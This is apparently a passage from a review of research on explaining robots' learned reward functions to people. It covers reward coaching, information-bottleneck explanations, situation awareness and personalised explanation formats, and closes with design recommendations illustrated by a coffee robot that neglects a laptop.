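A robot can also look for gaps in a person's understanding of a task. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), assume that someone who plays badly is acting sensibly on an incomplete reward. The robot predicts how a person would act under different partial versions of the true reward and finds the version that best matches their moves. It then tells them the one missing part that would most improve their play.

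The researchers tested this with 26 people who each filled a six-by-six board with coloured blocks alongside a robot. No row could repeat a colour, and blocks of the same colour couldn't touch. When a participant was about to make the board impossible to finish, the robot warned them. For some participants, it also explained which rule they would end up breaking.

Among people who received only the warning, 8 of 10 games failed, compared with 2 of 10 among people who also heard the reason. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02), although the researchers had not predicted it. Several people who heard only the warning said they hadn't believed it because the move looked fine. Those who heard the reason also rated the robot as more helpful. The other six participants made no mistakes that called for a warning.

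This method only works if the robot's own reward is correct. Tabrez and colleagues gave the robot the complete rules and didn't consider people who care about something the robot's reward leaves out, as the coffee robot's owner does. A robot that coached its owner on the assumption that its reward was right would treat their detours around the laptop as a misunderstanding. People might go along with this, since reasons made the robot's advice much more persuasive. One participant said the robot "made me question my understanding of the game."

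### What if the robot names the wrong feature?

Suppose the coffee robot has neglected the laptop but reports uncertainty about the cup's angle. The owner's new demonstrations focus on the angle, and the robot largely disregards anything they imply about the laptop. It also discounts the earlier demonstrations of the angle, which were good. The reward's weight on the laptop stays wrong, and the owner may assume they have fixed the problem.

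If the owner answered questions instead of giving demonstrations, the robot would discard the angle's correct weight and treat every answer as evidence about the angle alone. It would learn nothing about the laptop, no matter how many questions the owner answered.

Researchers have tested only in simulation what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature. In the May simulations, a robot that asked about random features, which were often the wrong ones, learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse reward. In the October simulations, when the robot wrongly flagged a feature it had already learned well, its performance dropped until the answers replaced what it had discarded. But the simulated people in both studies always did what the robot asked. A real owner might object that the angle is fine and the laptop is the problem, or might trust the robot and never look at the laptop.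 In both user studies by Merker and colleagues, the robot always named the right feature, so neither study shows which response is more common.

Owners might not reliably object. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), a study of people who label data for a learning system, warns that explanations might anchor people's judgement to the system's. It also points out that such systems tend to request labels for the cases they are least sure of, where their reasoning is least reliable. People who watched the robot arm often picked the wrong fault even without a misleading suggestion. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether a feature matters, which would at least give people a chance to say no. The researchers could test whether people would use that chance by repeating the May experiment with the wrong feature named in some rounds.

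The robot will also name the wrong feature, or none, when the one it needs isn't on its list, but it may still be able to tell that something is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), researchers recorded people pushing a robot arm to correct it, then estimated how well each push fitted the features the robot knew. The estimates were close to zero for pushes about an unknown feature and generally higher for pushes about known ones. A robot could stop and ask what it has missed when a push fits poorly, but its owner would have to name the feature.

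## How much to explain, and design guidance

An explanation of a robot's reward can range from naming one doubtful feature to listing every weight. In their 2023 experiments, Sanneman and colleagues generated explanations of many sizes between these extremes and measured how well people understood them and how much work they took.

### The information bottleneck

Sanneman and colleagues used the information bottleneck, a method that groups things to keep the information that helps predict a chosen quantity and drop the rest. Colour words involve a similar compromise. "Crimson" is more exact than "red", but a language with many such words takes more effort to use. Earlier research had found that colour names in many languages are close to the best possible balance between exactness and simplicity, which gave the researchers reason to think the same balance might suit explanations.

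Suppose X is a square on a grid, Y is the reward for being there, and Z is the group of squares that the explanation puts it in. The method looks for the groups that maximise

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) is informativeness, the number of bits about the reward that remain after grouping. I(X;Z) is complexity, the number of bits about the square itself that remain. A larger β penalizes complexity more, which produces fewer and larger groups.

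Complexity is defined as

I(X;Z) = D_KL[P(Z|X) ‖ P(Z)], averaged over X

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If all squares are equally likely and each belongs to exactly one region, this becomes

I(X;Z) = Σ p log₂(1/p), summed over the regions

where p is a region's share of the squares. A single region has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal regions have 1 bit, and four have 2.

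Reward distortion is the mean squared error a person would make by predicting each square's reward from its region:

D(Z;Y) = (1/n) Σ (Ŷ(Z) − Y)², summed over the n squares

The best prediction Ŷ(Z) is the average reward in the region.

In an invented example, a grid has four squares. From left to right, the top two are worth 0.9 and 0.7, and the bottom two are worth −0.7 and −0.9. A robot starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right in two moves, without moving diagonally. It should go through the top right, which is worth 0.7, rather than the bottom left, which is worth −0.7.

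| Regions shown | Complexity | Distortion | Route that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 0 bits | 0.65 | Neither |
| Left and right columns | 1 bit | 0.64 | Bottom left (wrong) |
| Top and bottom rows | 1 bit | 0.01 | Top right |
| Four separate squares | 2 bits | 0 | Top right |

The rows have average rewards of 0.8 and −0.8, so each square's reward is off by 0.1 and the distortion is 0.1² = 0.01. The columns average 0.1 and −0.1, so each square is off by 0.8 and the distortion is 0.64. The two maps are equally complex, but the column map is hardly more accurate than a single average for the whole grid, and it would mislead a reader.

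These two maps are equally informative. All four rewards are different, so either map narrows four possible rewards to two and keeps 1 bit. Sanneman and colleagues judged explanations by distortion instead because informativeness doesn't reflect that some prediction errors are worse than others.

### Heat maps of a grid

In the first experiment, people saw heat maps of a five-by-five grid, with each region coloured according to its reward. The experiment used two reward functions. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away, down to −1. In the random grid, each square had a random reward between −1 and 1.

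The maps had between one and eight regions. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers also made maps that grouped squares by their row or column instead of their reward. Each participant saw one map for each reward function. Participants ranked parts of the grid by reward, chose the best path and rated their workload. The researchers excluded six of the 51 people who completed the experiment for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers.

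The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| | Random grid | Manhattan grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

People understood the reward less well when the map distorted it more. The correlation of −0.97 is very strong for human answers, probably because people could see the map while ranking the squares and read the order from it, so their score depended mostly on the map's accuracy. Even with no distortion, though, a model fitted to both grids predicts a feature-ranking score of only 0.35 out of 1.

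The best-demonstration result is better evidence that people could use what they saw, because choosing a path requires more than reading the map. The model predicts a nearly perfect score with no distortion and about 0.8 with a distortion of 0.1.

Workload rose significantly with complexity when the researchers analysed the two grids together, at

workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

Doubling the number of equal regions adds one bit, and therefore 33.5 points of workload. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could set a limit on workload, find the complexity it allows, and choose the least distorted explanation at that level. A limit of 130 points would allow 1.5 bits, or slightly less than three equal regions. These figures apply only to this task, and the researchers warn that the relationship between complexity and workload may not be linear. Beyond some point, simplifying an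 explanation might make it harder to interpret.

### Heat maps of colours

The second experiment used 122 colours instead of squares. One reward equalled the colour's blueness, from 0 to 1. The other divided blueness into eight bands with unrelated rewards, so a blue value of 0.124 earned 0.5 while 0.126 earned −0.5. Some of the less useful heat maps grouped colours by redness. One split them into two groups with average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, so it gave people almost no information about the reward.

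Participants ranked colours by reward, then chose a path through a separate grid of coloured samples to collect the highest total. The researchers excluded two of the 47 people who finished.

| | Smooth reward | Reward in bands |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.24 (p = 0.06) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

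When the researchers combined the two rewards, the workload result became significant, but the best-demonstration result did not (p = 0.12). So there is no clear evidence that a less distorted explanation helped people choose a path in this task.

Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some people found the best path by luck even though their map was useless, just as someone with the single-region map of the four-square grid would pick the right route half the time. The second is that the display was harder to use than in the grid experiment, where the heat map covered the same squares that people had to cross. Here they had to find each sample's colour on a chart, look up its value, and apply that value to the path. Similar shades may also have been hard to tell apart. Researchers could measure the effect of luck by using a task with fewer good paths, and the effect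 of the display by printing the values on the samples.

The workload figures suggest that the display matters a lot. At zero complexity, the model for colours predicts a workload of 156 points, compared with 80 for the grid. This 76-point difference is larger than the increase the grid model predicts for two additional bits. The tasks and participants also differed, so the display may not explain all of it, but a designer who only counted regions would overlook the difference.

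The researchers also saw signs that grouping works better when similar inputs have similar rewards. The correlation between distortion and feature ranking was stronger for the Manhattan grid than for the random one, and stronger for the smooth colour reward than for the banded one. This evidence is weak, because the correlation between distortion and best demonstration was slightly stronger for the random grid.

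### An undistorted explanation can hide a fault

Neither experiment included a faulty reward, and the method could make one harder to find because it keeps only what predicts the robot's reward. The coffee robot gives the laptop no weight, so an explanation could omit the laptop, the one thing the robot's owner needs to see, and still score perfectly on distortion.

Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single true reward and isn't enough when users have different priorities. Measuring distortion against the owner's intended reward would reveal the missing laptop, but anyone with that reward written down could compare it with the robot's directly. The method also needs the complete reward to generate its groups, and the exact version may be too slow for large problems.

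### What each person needs to know

The right amount of explanation also depends on the person's job. Researchers who study pilots and other users of automation describe what people need to know as situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition has three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen soon. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply these levels to explanations:

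- Perception covers what the system did or is doing.
- Comprehension covers why it did that, in terms of its goals.
- Projection covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

To decide what to explain, the designer lists a person's goals, breaks them into smaller goals, and identifies the decisions each one requires. The designer works out what the person needs to know at each level to make those decisions. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a planetary rover with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its research. While the rover travels between two research sites, the engineer might need to know its battery level, the power needed to reach the next site, and whether enough will remain to work there.

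The same procedure might give these results for three people who deal with the coffee robot.

| Person and decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: is the reward ready to use? | The path and its feature values | Every feature and weight, including zeros | How the path changes if a weight changes or an object moves |
| Operator of several robots: should I step in? | Where each robot is and what it is carrying | Why a robot has stopped or changed route | Which robot will soon need help |
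| Household user: can I leave my laptop here? | Where the robot is taking the cup | What it keeps away from and what it ignores | How close it will pass to the laptop, and what would make it keep farther away |

Reward weights support comprehension, but people can't always project a robot's behavior from them. Sanneman and Shah note that a skilled engineer may be able to work out what a system will do from its goals and costs, but that the calculations are often too long or complicated. Lee's participants had this problem in the skateboard world. An explanation for a household user should therefore state the distance to the laptop, so that the user doesn't have to calculate it from the weights.

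People also need their limited attention for other tasks. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to limit how much each explanation contains and how often explanations arrive. They cite an old rule of thumb that people can hold seven items in short-term memory, give or take two. By this rule, the household user could remember the coffee robot's three weights, but an operator with five such robots could not remember all 15.

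Researchers can test whether people have the information they need by pausing a simulation at random moments and asking questions. This method, called SAGAT, has a good record of predicting human performance in other fields. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) adapted it for people working with a robot, with questions about what the robot was doing, which features its policy considered, what it would do next, and what input would lead to a better action. For the coffee robot, a researcher could pause the simulation as the cup approaches the laptop, ask the owner how close it will pass, and then ask whether that is acceptable. The last question is an addition to SAGAT, which compares people's answers with the facts, not with what they want.

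Sanneman and Shah propose SAFE-AI and illustrate it with the rover, but they don't test it. It also depends on someone thinking of the right decisions. The laptop appears in the table only because the household user's decision is about it. If the designer had written "where should the robot put the cup?", the procedure might have left the laptop out as irrelevant. Adding the decision "is the robot ignoring anything I care about?" for every user would help, although users would still have to think of an answer.

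### People differ in what suits them

Two people with the same job may do best with different explanations. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) had 17 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that explanations of wrong suggestions would mention something irrelevant, such as the time of day.

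On average, people liked explanations written as sentences best and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with them than with saliency maps. But over a quarter of participants did best with another format. The group as a whole preferred saliency maps to decision trees, though 20% of participants preferred decision trees.

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that explanations need to be personalised. Their performance data are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each person completed only three tasks with each format. Even if sentences suited everyone best, some people would do better with another format by chance over so few tasks.

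*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports the full project, which had two studies. In the first, with 30 participants, sentences again did best on most measures, and the format people preferred did not predict the one they performed best with. Decision trees were the slowest to read and the least popular, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them. The researchers suggest that the trees made it easier to see why the last decision had been wrong. Trees might therefore be useful to a designer, who has more time to read them than someone at a junction.

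The second study tested a system that chose the format for each person. The probability of showing each format was

λ × preference + (1 − λ) × performance

The preference term came from the person's feedback, and the performance term came from their mistakes with each format. The system set λ high when it predicted that the person would turn the correct way, and low when it predicted a mistake. People therefore tended to get their preferred format when there was little risk of a mistake, and the format they performed best with when the risk was higher.

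Each of the 60 participants used the balanced system and one alternative, so each comparison had 15 people on average. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced system than with one that followed only their preferences (p = 0.02), and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04). The balanced system also did better than randomly chosen formats, but it did not differ significantly from giving everyone sentences or from choosing formats only by performance.

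This is reasonable evidence against just giving people the format they like. It doesn't show that personalisation is better than a good default, although Silva and colleagues point out that designers often don't know the best default in advance. Their system also needed data on the correct turn at every junction to count people's mistakes. A coffee robot with a wrong reward has no correct answers to compare against, so it would count its owner's justified objections as mistakes.

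### Rules for designers

Designers should start with the decision the user has to make. No one has compared reward explanations designed this way with others, so this advice rests on argument alone. But it does guard against a risk that Sanneman and colleagues raise, which is that engineers may choose detailed explanations that the actual users find too demanding.

If a reward has few features, designers should show all the weights. The 2022 experiments by Sanneman and Shah support this, though fuller explanations were associated with higher workload. No study has established how many features are too many. Lee's results show that even three weights may not be enough when predicting the robot's behavior takes a lot of calculation, so people should then also get examples and practice questions. The list should include weights of zero, though this advice is based only on argument, not on experiments.

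If there are many features, designers should group those with similar weights. The 2022 experiments support grouping, but in the heat-map experiments people understood less when the groups distorted the reward. Designers can calculate this distortion before showing the explanation. Sanneman's thesis adds that low distortion isn't sufficient, because groups also have to suit the domain, the context and the user. Designers should also mark any feature whose weight is far from its group's average, though this advice is again based on argument rather than experiment. For example, if the bowl and the fork have weights of 0.6 and the laptop has 0, the average of 0.4 for "keeping clear of objects" looks reasonable but hides the fact that the reward gives no weight to keeping clear of the laptop.

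An explanation should appear where the person will use it. For the coffee robot, this could mean shading a picture of the table to show where the robot prefers to go, instead of printing a separate chart. The difference between the grid and colour experiments suggests that this helps, but no experiment has tested the same reward with both kinds of display.

Explanations should show what the robot could have done instead. In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, seeing alternative routes with their gains and losses made people much better at judging whether a robot's route matched stated priorities. This is the most direct evidence for any of these rules that an explanation can help people notice wrong weights. But the contrasts can't cover a feature that nobody thought of.

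A robot learning from a person should name the feature it is uncertain about. In the May study by Merker and colleagues, this improved the learned reward, but mostly because the robot also changed how it learned from the new demonstrations, so designers need to make both changes. In simulations, the method also had an advantage when two features needed attention, though the size of the advantage depended on the pair. Researchers haven't tested the two-feature case with people, so naming one feature at a time is safer. The robot could also ask first whether the feature matters, which is a sensible but untested precaution.

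Studies should test explanations with faulty rewards as well as sound ones. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers often accepted incorrect assertions, and in Booth and colleagues' study, many experts submitted faulty rewards. A test with only sound rewards would reveal neither problem. The driving studies are a useful model because they mixed good and bad advice, but they also taught people what sign of an error to look for. A test for reward designers should include some faults without an obvious sign, such as a missing feature. This last recommendation is based on how rewards go wrong, not on an experimental result.

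Designers should record how confident people are in each answer and compare that with whether they are right. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for those programmers and for Lee's participants who saw only the weights. A designer who relied on confidence alone would have kept those explanations as they were. Nobody has tested whether recording confidence leads to better designs, so the evidence supports the need for the check more than its benefits. Sanneman and Shah similarly argue that trust should match what a system can do, because people overuse systems they trust too much and avoid those they trust too little.

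In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 286 people answered questions with an agent's help. Participants rated probability scores, which show the agent's confidence, as less explanatory than sentences, similar past cases, or descriptions of what would have changed the answer.

Designers should choose an explanation format based on how well people perform with it, not how much they like it. The driving studies directly support this. Plain sentences are a reasonable first choice for household users because people without training did well with them on average, but the explanations in those studies were about navigation advice, not rewards. Designers should therefore test at least one other format too, score each person separately, and ask enough questions to tell a real difference from luck.
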